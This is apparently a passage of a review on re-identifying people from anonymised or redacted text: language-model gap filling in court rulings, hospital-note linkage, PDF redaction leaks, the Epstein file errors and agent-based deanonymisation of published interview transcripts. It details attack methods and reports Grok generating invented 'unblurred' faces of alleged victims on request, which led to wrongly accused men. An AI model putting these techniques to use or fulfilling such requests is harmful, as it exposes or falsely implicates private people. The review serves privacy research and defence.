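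Suppose the system gets "shipyard" right 95% of the time but the year only 50% of the time if it has to start there, and that after each right guess it has a 90% chance of getting the next one right. Working from left to right, it gets all three right with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. Working from right to left, it does so with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%.

Something similar may have happened in Charpentier and Lison's example of a Polish ruling. The passage has five gaps: the application number, the applicant's name, the date of the application, the name of the government's representative and the date the court decided to notify the government. Without a database, GLM gave the applicant and the representative the same wrong name and filled both dates with "the same day". At level 3, it got the representative right, presumably because he appears in other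 Polish rulings. It got the other four wrong, and the name it chose for the applicant seems to belong to someone else who took Poland to court. Adding the original corrected only one of the dates, and GLM kept the wrong name for the applicant.

In October 2025, Charpentier and Lison, in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tested whether a better order would help. They used the same 127 rulings but a new search model and a different language model, Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters. The system filled the gaps from top to bottom, from bottom to top, in random order, or starting with the easiest. To find the easiest gaps, it used entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is:

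> H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In the usual definition, each pᵢ is the probability of one possible answer. If the model gives one town a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives four towns 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits, and the system should leave that gap until later.

The paper instead describes the pᵢ as the probabilities of the tokens that make up the missing words. Taken literally, this definition would rank some gaps badly. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.01 would score 0.07 bits and one with a probability of 0.5 would score 0.5 bits, so the system would fill in the much less likely answer first. The experiment may still have used the usual definition. The system calculated the entropies only once, at the start. Updating them after every guess would multiply the work by (*n* + 1)/2 for *n* gaps, or by about 50 for a ruling with 100 gaps.

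They also had the system fill each ruling several times in different orders and then take a vote. For each gap, it added up the probabilities behind each candidate and chose the one with the highest total. If two runs suggest Eastport with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third suggests Millbrook with 0.6, Eastport wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Finally, they repeated the experiment with a reasoning version of Qwen3. These are the exact-match results for some of the combinations:

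| Method | General documents | With the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, top to bottom | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary model, easiest first | 12.1% | 42.8% |
| Ordinary model, vote over two orders | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary model, vote over all orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning model, easiest first | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning model, vote over all orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Unlike in the Eastport example, the order made little difference with general documents, because most guesses were wrong in any order and there were few correct ones to inform later guesses. Voting across orders helped more, because an error that depends on one order is unlikely to appear in all the others.

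The reasoning model took about 25 times as long as the ordinary one, and whether the extra time was worthwhile depended on the database. The reasoning model clearly did better when the originals were available. With only general documents, the ordinary model matched the reasoning model's best single run by voting over all the orders. Voting over just two orders, top to bottom and bottom to top, gave most of that improvement and took about four hours of computing instead of 75. All these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

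With the originals in the database, the best method restored 81.5% of the direct identifiers but only 55.2% of the quasi-identifiers, reversing the earlier pattern. This is probably because a name is as easy to copy as anything else once the search has found the right page, and a page may have only one applicant but a dozen dates. It is hard to be sure, because the search model and the language model had both changed. Without the originals, no method in either paper restored more than 8% of the direct identifiers.

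### Swiss rulings and the problem of public originals

In an earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus used language models to try to name people in court rulings whose originals were secret. They worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knew who the people were and could check the guesses. The models identified one person out of 7,673 anonymised rulings from 2019.

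Even at the time, this was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The models had no search tool, and the two that found that person were small ones trained on legal text. GPT-4, by far the strongest model in the study, was given only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It kept answering that the person was not in the text, but it may have been refusing to name people rather than failing to identify them.

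GPT-4 did much better when it had news articles to draw on. With a law student's help, Nyffenegger and colleagues had matched seven rulings to newspaper articles by hand, using clues such as the file number or the length of a prison sentence. They built a database of about 100 articles on each case and 1,000 unrelated ones. GPT-4 then identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name of only one. It missed the two that people had found easiest. This result is a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do on rulings in general, because the team had chosen cases they already knew could be solved.

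*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited this study as showing that the current risk is low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings, although the study's models were by then two years out of date. Today's models are much stronger and can search by themselves, so the one-in-7,673 result is now mainly of historical interest.

The same models seemed far more capable on Wikipedia. Given five guesses and the first 1,000 characters of a biography with the name masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the right name in 71% of cases. "Max Orwell" would have counted as correct for George Orwell. People with long Wikipedia pages are better known than most litigants, and those pages were very probably in GPT-4's training data. When Nyffenegger and colleagues paraphrased the biographies, the average score of five other models fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. This doesn't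 rule out contamination, since models can retain more than a text's exact wording.

Charpentier and Lison acknowledge the same problem with their first study, because both the biographies and the Strasbourg rulings are online in full. If their models saw these texts in training, the scores are too high. Level 1 gives some idea of how much this matters, because at that level the model has no database and can only use its memory and the context. GLM restored 6.3% of the gaps in the biographies and 0.8% of those in the rulings, so it can't have remembered much. A larger model might remember far more, which would make it hard to tell whether it found an answer in the database or already knew it.

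The law students who masked the rulings for Pilán and colleagues faced this problem too, so they were to assume that an attacker knew anything on the web except the ruling itself. Without that exception, masking would have been pointless, because anyone can find the original by searching for a few of its remaining phrases. Level 4 is therefore the realistic case for these rulings, while the lower levels are relevant to documents whose originals have never been public.

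### Real hospital notes

Hospital notes are a better test, because the originals are private and a model is unlikely to have seen them. In *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024), researchers used three standard tools to mask the notes of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, then trained a model to match each masked note to the right patient in a database of several thousand. The database held details such as date of birth, sex, address and record number. Even after the best tool had masked over 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of the notes correctly. In one case, age, sex and home city were enough to identify the patient, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

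An outsider would find this much harder, because the attack needs the patient database and tens of thousands of other notes masked with the same tool. Morris and colleagues also chose notes that mentioned many of the details in the database, because an early version of the model was right only 5% of the time when it used each patient's first note. The 9% therefore does not measure the risk for a typical note. Quasi-identifiers explained about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes, so better detection of names and record numbers would not have prevented all of them.

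Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a much larger set of 222,949 notes from another New York hospital system, NYU Langone. They removed the identifiers listed in US health-privacy rules and trained a small model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the note's year and month. The model predicted sex correctly over 99.7% of the time, probably because pronouns and conditions such as pregnancy reveal it. It predicted the month only slightly better than chance.

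They then looked up the predicted facts in a database of patients and picked someone at random from those who matched. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as always guessing the most common values. The attacker had advantages, including labelled notes to train on and a database containing every patient. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the attack used no other clues to narrow down the matches.

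Some of the information about where patients lived came from the medical content itself. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 at predicting a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone. It scored 78.4 with the whole redacted note and 82.8 with the unredacted one. Removing the listed identifiers therefore did little to hide where patients lived, and a redactor can't remove the diagnosis without making the note useless for most medical research.

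Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and conclude that accepting such a risk would expose more than 800,000 people. That doesn't follow, because the rate depends on the size of the database. If ten times as many people match the predicted facts, a random pick is only a tenth as likely to be the right person.

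## Blacked-out government and court files

Someone trying to read the blacked-out words in a classified memo usually can't search for the original, because no public copy exists. But if they know the font, they can use the width of a black bar to rule out most words, then use grammar and knowledge of the world to rule out many of those that fit.

### One word in a presidential memo

In April 2004, the US government declassified an intelligence memo to President George W. Bush for the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. David Naccache, a cryptographer at the smart-card company Gemplus, saw the memo on television and set it as a puzzle for Claire Whelan, a graduate student he was helping to supervise at Dublin City University. They tried to recover the blacked-out word in a sentence saying that an operative of the group Egyptian Islamic Jihad "told an ████████ service" that Osama bin Laden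 was planning to use the operative's access to the US for a terrorist strike.

Whelan took just under a week. Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, and Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, describe the steps:

1. Whelan's software straightened the scan, which was tilted by about half a degree, and identified the font as Arial.
2. It compared the width of the bar with the width of every word in an electronic dictionary. Allowing an error of three pixels either way, 1,530 words fitted.
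3. A grammar program kept the 346 words that would make sense in the sentence.
4. A person skimmed those and dropped oddities such as "acetose". Seven remained: "Ugandan", "Ukrainian", "Egyptian", "uninvited", "incursive", "indebted" and "unofficial".
5. Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian", because Uganda and Ukraine were less likely to have such information.

Once the width was known, the grammar program removed about 2.1 bits of uncertainty and the person skimming the list removed 5.6, so human judgement narrowed the options more than the software did. The software could have done slightly better by ruling out "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian", which begin with a "y" sound and would have followed "a" in the memo, not "an". That leaves "Egyptian" as the only nationality on the list. This answer is very plausible, but neither article reports any official confirmation. The same is true of the pair's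 conclusion that South Korea was probably the country hidden in a Defense Department memo on Iraq's military use of civilian helicopters.

A language model can now do the last three steps at once. Suppose (the figures are invented) that from the sentence alone a model gives "Israeli" a probability of 0.3, "Egyptian" 0.2 and "Italian" 0.1, with 0.4 spread over everything else. Measuring the bar rules out "Israeli" and "Italian", which are much too short, but leaves "Egyptian" and some other words that fit. If the model gives those other words a combined probability of only 0.02, the probability of "Egyptian" rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.22, or about 91%.

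Readers can also narrow down a redacted word without measuring the blacked-out space. In 2020, a US court released a redacted deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell, Jeffrey Epstein's associate, that still contained an alphabetised index (Schneier, 2020, *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition*). If a blacked-out index entry stands between "market" and "match", for example, the hidden word must begin with "mar", "mas" or "mat".

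### Character positions in PDF files

Naccache and Whelan had to work from a blurry scan. A PDF made directly from a word processor is far more precise, because it can specify each character's position to within 1/6,000 of an inch. Bland and colleagues showed how much this precision reveals about a name even after the redactor has properly deleted it.

The width of a blacked-out gap reveals some information about the hidden text. In Times New Roman, "m" has a width that no other letter shares, while "i", "j", "l" and "t" are all equally wide. Width can't distinguish some words, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral", which are exactly as wide as each other.

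The other part comes from the visible text after the gap. Microsoft Word lays out a page using character widths that differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. When it exports the page, it adds up the differences along each line and shifts the next character to compensate whenever the total gets large enough. The letters of a name therefore affect where the shifts fall later in the line. If someone redacts the name after exporting the file, those shifts usually stay, and they may differ between two names of equal width.

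Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools that an ordinary user would find by searching the web:

| What remained in the file | Tools |
|---|---|
| All the text under the bar | PDFzorro, PDFescape Online |
| The exact width and the nudges | PDFelement, PDF Studio, Foxit, Nitro |
| The width without the original nudges | OpenText Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| An approximate width, in an image of the page | Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com, Adobe Acrobat |

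Some tools belonged in more than one row, depending on the settings. Acrobat kept the nudges if the user postponed saving, and PDFzorro's locking option turned the page into an image. Brava also revealed how many characters were missing, because it replaced each one with a space.

The researchers exploited these leaks with a program that tries every name on a list and keeps those that would have put the remaining characters exactly where they are. They first tested it on simulated redactions. An American surname, chosen according to how common it is, carries about 13.1 bits of information. In Courier, where only the number of letters shows, the page leaked 2.7 bits. In Times New Roman, a PDF laid out like those from Google Docs leaked 7.8 bits, and picking the most common surname that fitted was right 28% of the time. A PDF from older versions of Word leaked 10.8 bits, and the guess was right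 59% of the time. With Calibri, long the default font in Microsoft Office, the older versions of Word leaked 12.2 bits and the guess was right 81% of the time. For a first name and surname together, the best result was 38%.

The program did much worse on real documents. The researchers ran it on 778 redactions in released US government records, nearly all of them personal names. For over half, nothing on their list fitted, often because the name was written in a form they hadn't included. In the records released under the Freedom of Information Act, the program typically left about 500 possible names, and it narrowed them to one only three times. When the paper's abstract refers to effectively "deredacting" hundreds of redactions, in most cases it means producing a long list that probably includes the right name.

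The researchers could check two names exactly, because the courts had left the text under the black bars. The program returned 24 candidates for one name and 210 for the other. Each list included the right name, but it wasn't the most common one on either list, so the simulations' rule of guessing the most common name would have picked the wrong person both times.

An attacker who already has a short list of possible names is much more likely to identify the hidden one. For the Freedom of Information records, the program cut the list of names by a factor of about 3,000 on average. If the hidden name must belong to one of 300 employees, the chance that at least one wrong name also fits is only about one in ten.

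### Why long passages are safer

Each extra hidden word multiplies the number of possible texts, but the layout doesn't reveal correspondingly more information. The researchers' English dictionary had about 63,000 words, which makes roughly 4 billion pairs. If the layout supplies 13 bits of information, about 500,000 pairs remain. With three hidden words and the same 13 bits, about 30 billion combinations would remain. Naccache said in 2004 that having more than two or three consecutive hidden words would severely limit the technique, and that whole paragraphs were "impossible to tackle".

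A language model can discard most of those combinations as nonsense, but an enormous number remain. By Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, a hidden sentence of 60 characters contains about 60 bits. Subtracting 13 leaves 47 bits, or more than 100 trillion equally likely sentences. Numbers are also safe from this kind of measurement, because digits in most fonts have the same width. In a sample of 100 real redactions, 26 were phrases too long to attack, 17 were numbers and 52 were personal names, which are the most exposed.

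Bland and colleagues warn that extending a redaction bar over the words next to a name offers little protection if a model can guess those words. For example, if a bar covers "the witness" and the surname that follows, a model that is sure of the first two words can subtract their width and measure the surname as before.

The makers of PDFzorro and PDFescape had fixed their tools by the time the study came out in 2023. Microsoft and Adobe had acknowledged that the attacks were possible but, as far as the researchers knew, had made no changes that would help much. In March 2024, Maxwell Bland commented on a blog post by Schneier (2024) that the tool used to redact an email involving Elon Musk still revealed character counts. Converting pages to images helps somewhat, reducing the leak from about 11 bits to 8 in a trial with ten names. It is safer to replace the name with meaningless text in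 the original Word document before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency recommends.

### Guessing from context alone

Around 2013, Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, began to consider whether software could predict redacted text without any measurements. He led the Declassification Engine, a project that collected declassified US records and looked for patterns in them. According to Nautilus' *A computer program that hacks language exposes US secrets*, the software learned statistical associations between the text and the redactions. *Predicting the text in redacted documents is close to reality* (Steadman, 2013) has a more optimistic headline than Connelly's own view, which was that prediction "might be possible"; he had not decided whether to do it. Columbia Journalism Review called this one of the project's most ambitious and "legally tenuous" ideas.

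Agencies often release the same document several times with different parts blacked out. Poynter describes the project's more practical tool, the Redaction Archive, which, instead of guessing the hidden words, looked for another version in which they were visible. By the time Connelly published a book about the project in 2023, the researchers had turned to training software to decide which records should stay secret and which an agency could safely release, according to The Bulwark's *Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification*.

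The Columbian's *Could A.I. un-redact the Mueller report* describes a 2019 public demonstration in which engineers used the language model BERT to guess redacted words in the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The engineers could not check their guesses because the hidden words were still secret.

*RedactedGPT*, a student project by Rosebush and Sahak at the University of Toronto, avoided this problem by masking words that were already public. They used the 9/11 Commission's report and six declassified documents about the September 11 attacks. They picked 72 keywords, such as "CIA" and "Bin Laden", and masked either a keyword or a word next to one. BERT's ten best guesses included the right word 93% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-2, which can use only the text before the gap.

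The 93% came from a very easy test, which hid only one word at a time and allowed ten guesses for each. The answers came from a set of 590 words, and the students had trained BERT on other examples from the same documents. Some of the hidden words were obvious, such as the "al" before "Qaeda". The students couldn't generate plausible predictions for the passages that the government had actually blacked out. Their conclusion that models "can bypass redaction provided sufficient context" therefore goes well beyond their results.

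Current models would surely do better than BERT and GPT-2, but nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 on government files whose redacted words are known. The closest substitute is Charpentier and Lison's work on European court rulings, where the models restored few names unless they had the originals. Documents that agencies have released twice would make a good test, because a researcher could give a model the more heavily redacted version and score its guesses against the fuller one. However, the fuller version might be in the model's training data, and words that an agency later released may be easier to guess than those it still withholds.

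### Why a guess at a secret can't be scored

A model asked to fill in a paragraph that is still secret will usually write something fluent, but fluency shows only that the guess resembles other text of its kind. A paragraph about a covert payment might fit the gap as well as one about a failed surveillance operation, and a model could write either in convincing official prose.

Agreement among several models doesn't prove that they have recovered the right words, because they may have learned the same associations from the same sources. A good score on known passages isn't conclusive either, because agencies don't redact at random. They may have hidden a passage because it contains something a reader would not expect from the rest of the page.

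A reader can use measurements to discard a guess that doesn't fit the bar, but they rarely prove a guess right, because hundreds of others may fit too. Bland and colleagues advise using the whole technique to rule out candidates rather than to determine what a redaction says.

David Leppik, a reader of Schneier's blog, argued in 2024 that language models are the wrong tool for recovering redacted text. He said that either too many answers fit for a guess to be useful, or so few fit that a simple program with the right list would find them all, and that in both cases people would believe the model because it looks like magic. Misplaced belief is a real danger, but models can still help an attacker draw up the list. In another comment on the same post, Bland wrote that his team had used a language model much like an automated web search, and that in several cases this had turned up enough information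 to confirm a name. Those guesses were trustworthy because of the independent evidence, not the model's confidence. The team had to word its prompts carefully, since a hint about the expected answer could bias the guesses towards it.

### What went wrong with the Epstein files

Many redactions can be undone without any guessing, as the US Justice Department's release of its files on Epstein shows. In December 2025, readers found that they could copy text from under the bars in an exhibit from a Virgin Islands civil case against the executors of Epstein's estate. Washington Examiner reporters did the same, according to the newspaper's article *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. The exhibit was one of the older documents that Wyatt distinguished from the properly redacted files released that month.

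His finding doesn't extend to the much larger release of 30 January 2026, which contained more than 3 million pages. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) report in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that readers could reveal some of the hidden text by double-clicking on it. Elsewhere, thin lines crossed out email addresses without hiding them, and names blacked out in one copy of a document were visible in another. Lawyers said the errors had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. One woman had received death threats after 51 entries exposed her banking details. The department withdrew several thousand documents and other items.

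Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the scale of the problem at 0.001% of the material, but the department said in a statement quoted in NPR's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) that 0.1% of the pages had exposed information identifying victims. That is 100 times Blanche's figure and amounts to more than 3,000 pages.

People who had already copied the files still had them after they were taken down. DW obtained an early copy of the archive and found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's website by mid-February. It also found two versions of a call to a tip line. One had a bleep over the caller's phone number, while the other revealed the number and the caller's full name.

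Readers also identified people by connecting documents. The department had blacked out the recipient of a 2009 email from Epstein. After a congressman hinted at who it was, Blanche replied that the name was visible in a separate file. CNN reports that this file was an email from an Emirati businessman. In another document, the department had hidden the name of an alleged co-conspirator but left a description of what the person had done. According to *What's Redacted in the New Epstein Files and What Isn't*, The New York Times identified this person as someone named in Epstein's 2007 agreement with federal prosecutors. The second case is closer to inference, but it also depended on a document that gave the name. None of these reports describes a language model working out a hidden name from context.

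Even a correctly recovered name can mislead people about what the redaction means. Two members of Congress complained that the Justice Department had redacted the names of six men in the Epstein files for no apparent reason, and one of them then made the names public. CBS News' *Khanna names 6 men who he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports that the department later said some of the men had no ties to Epstein.

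### Invented faces and wrongly accused people

Some people used AI to try to see behind the redactions, mostly to uncover faces. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes users of the social network X asking its chatbot, Grok, to "unblur" photographs of Epstein's alleged victims. One such post had over 17.6 million views. Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children’s Faces in the Epstein Files* reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found 31 such requests between 30 January and 5 February, and that Grok produced images in response to 27 of them. The faces were invented, because a solid box leaves nothing of the face underneath. Hair, clothes and posture fit a vast number of different faces, so an image generator draws one that looks plausible. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat discussed the practice in CP24's *AI and the Epstein files* (2026), which warns that false information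 and fake images are spreading as a result.

A face invented by a model can look like a real person's. On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of the US immigration service, ICE, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, users of X had asked Grok to remove the mask from a still image, and the result was circulating with a man's name attached. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved* (2026) reports that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One, a gun shop owner in Missouri, woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. Another was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

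Nobody established where the name came from, so it may not have come from the picture. PolitiFact (2026) reported that the shop owner resembled the generated face, which probably made the accusation more convincing. Hany Farid, an expert on digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear image can still be useless for identifying anyone.

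In 2004, responding to Naccache and Whelan's demonstration, an intelligence expert warned that rumours about words that probably fit might do as much harm as releasing the full text. A wrong name in a filled-in document, like the one Charpentier and Lison's system gave the Polish applicant, could do similar damage.

Journalists identified the actual ICE agent without reconstructing his face. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned that a car had dragged him the previous June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named the agent.

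## Naming the person behind an anonymised transcript

An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as web search, can now do the same kind of detective work as the journalists in the Minneapolis case, starting from an interview from which a redactor has removed every name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the job into four steps:

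1. Pick out the facts that could help identify the speaker, such as a job, a town or an unusual project.
2. Search for people who fit them.
3. Compare the likeliest candidates with the full text.
4. Judge how certain the best match is, and give no name if it isn't certain enough.

In an invented example, a woman tells an interviewer that she restores church organs, trained as a chemist and moved to an island two years ago. None of these facts identifies her on its own. A search for organ restorers on islands finds three people. According to a local newspaper, one of them used to work in a laboratory but has lived on the island for six years. Either the speaker was vague about the date or this is the wrong woman. An agent that always gives its best guess will name her anyway, so the number of wrong names depends heavily on the fourth step.

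A patient investigator could do all of this by hand. Language models mainly lower the cost. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per online profile for work that could take a person hours.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, announced on 4 December that Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The company recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists through crowdworking platforms. All of them agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and the company published all the transcripts with some details redacted.

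Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists. She had her first results within a day of the release, according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026). The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the initial idea to the final output, which is close to asking for a summary of a paper.

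A model first found 24 transcripts that discussed at least one published work. For each one, an agent searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in every match. Li repeated the searches until no new matches rated "very high" appeared. Seven interviews had a match with that rating, and Li accepted six after reading the transcripts and publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

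The six matches are 25% of the 24 transcripts Li selected because they mentioned something an agent could look up, but only about 5% of all the scientists. Linking a transcript to a paper also doesn't always identify the speaker. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the speaker's role in the project shows which one it was.

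The seventh scientist was apparently describing a paper still under review. The agent found earlier papers by nearly the same team, but Li didn't count this as a success. The match will probably be easy to find once the paper is published.

Being identified could embarrass these people. Some had doubted their own technical skills, criticised collaborators or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. In the general workforce group, 69% of participants mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. Li also found that the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out some identifying details bit by bit, so participants may not have noticed how much they had revealed.

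Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release to suggest taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for their consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It also reworded the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

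The participants gave Anthropic permission to publish, but that doesn't show what they expected to happen. The interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic kept to this literally, since it attributed nothing to anyone, but a participant could easily have taken the assurance as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic has since used the tool to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries.

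### Later counts on the same interviews

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the transcripts of 33 of the scientists who had talked about past research, and it named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) confirmed the identities of six scientists in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In one case, their agent matched a participant's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public profile. It is unclear whether these are the same scientists as Li's six, since neither paper names anyone.

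Li's group later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counts 53 interviews that an agent could trace to one person or to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. An appendix to *AgentDoxx* gives a stricter count of 43, or 3.4%.

To get that figure, the researchers first ran an agent once on every interview. It gave 124 confident answers, of which 61 named a person, three named a business and 60 only pointed to Anthropic's dataset. When the researchers reran the agent on those 60 interviews, it named a person for 11 of them. They then ran the search up to four times for each of the 72 interviews with a named person, and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. Only 42 of the 72 passed, which is a good reason to distrust any count based on a single run. A second method added one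 more match.

Even the 43 are unproven, because nobody outside the project has a list of the participants. An agent can name the same wrong person four times, especially if that person has a web page and the right one doesn't. The number of identifiable participants could also be higher, because the agent used for this count ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

### Accounts with known owners

Researchers can't easily measure how well these attacks work on people who are really anonymous, because they don't know who those people are. Lermen and colleagues therefore used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify the users. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right,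 was 90%. Its recall, the share of all the users that it correctly identified, was 67%.

They also built a matching system that doesn't use the open web. It takes one profile and looks for another by the same person in a fixed pool of candidates. They tested it on three datasets:

- **LinkedIn and Hacker News:** the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users.
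- **Film forums:** it had to match what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in the main film forum to what they wrote in five smaller ones, using only the films they mentioned and their opinions of them.
- **Before and after:** it had to match 5,000 Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, with a gap of a year in between, in a pool of 10,000 candidates.

A matching system can be set to guess only when it is very sure, which raises precision but lowers recall. This table shows recall on the first dataset at two levels of precision:

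| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then reasoning models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. The embedding search compares profile summaries by meaning. It often ranks the right person near the top but not first, so having one model choose from the top 100 and another check the choice helps a lot.

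The classical method did badly because it needs neatly structured tables. It is adapted from a 2008 attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Ko and colleagues reran that attack on Netflix data, with a pool of 1,000 users and deliberately blurred ratings and dates. With eight ratings per person, the classical method and GPT-5 both identified about 99% of users. With only two, GPT-5 identified 79%, the classical method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore help most when the clues are sparse or appear in ordinary prose.

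In the other two datasets, identification depended heavily on what people had written. In the film forums, recall at 90% precision was only 8.5% overall, ranging from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In the before-and-after test, where the system could use everything in people's comments, it found about a third of users at 99% precision.

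The task gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only slowly. With LinkedIn and Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extending the trend suggests about 45% with a million, though nobody has tested this. Recall for the embedding search alone fell further over the same range, from 47.6% to 26.6%.

A harder problem for an attacker is that the person may not be in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

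> Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. Of those targets, T is the share the system matches correctly and M is the share it matches to somebody else. F is the share of targets outside the pool whom it matches to someone in it.

Suppose a system correctly identifies 40% of the targets who are in its candidate pool, matches 4% of them to the wrong person, and matches 1% of the targets who aren't in the pool to someone who is. If every target is in the pool, precision (the share of matches that are correct) is 0.4 ÷ 0.44, or 91%. If only one target in 100 is in the pool, precision falls to 28% with the same three rates, because wrong matches for targets outside the pool outnumber the correct matches.

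Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find at least 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. Their data can't really support this. By their own formula, the system would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people outside the pool, and they tested only about 5,000. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be hundreds of times higher than the claim allows.

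The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden. The recall figures are therefore probably too high for someone who is careful to protect a pseudonym.

### Synthetic interviews with real people behind them

For *AgentDoxx*, Li and Jianing Wen created interviews with people whose identities they knew. They started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and linked to web pages about their work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a fictional eight-question interview with each person, using facts from those pages and questions modelled on Anthropic's. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and blocked r/IAmA from the search results. Thirty people tried to tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

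The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of these five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company watching for misuse. Stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what an attacker can do now.

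The best result, 48%, is about 14 times the 3.4% that the same researchers confirmed in Anthropic's real interviews. Much of the difference must come from the people in each set. Everyone in the synthetic set had chosen to publicise themselves, and the facts in their interviews came from web pages about them. A real office worker may have said nothing that appears online. The count for the real interviews also used a smaller model and a stricter test. The 48% is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for a professional with a website, but not for people in general.

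Counting only confident answers, the configurations correctly named an average of 51% of the professors in this group but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research area and publications are indexed online and together may fit only one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91.2% of the time, but even with the best configuration, the name appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews. Searching for longer didn't necessarily help, as the average run time of the five best configurations ranged from 41 to 258 seconds.

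The first answer contained nearly half of the facts that appeared in the interviews, because people begin by explaining what they do. Agents searching for Anthropic's real participants also often used details from the opening exchange, so a redactor with limited time should probably start there.

### Recalling a name or discovering it

Without a search tool, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training. An agent with a search tool may therefore already have the name and use the web only to check it.

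To separate the two, the researchers compared when the person's name first appeared in the search results with when the agent first typed it into a query. If the agent searched for the name before any result had shown it, the name must have come from the model's memory. They called this corroboration. If the agent searched for the name only after seeing it in a result, they called it discovery. (In the remaining cases, the agent gave the right answer without ever searching for the name.)

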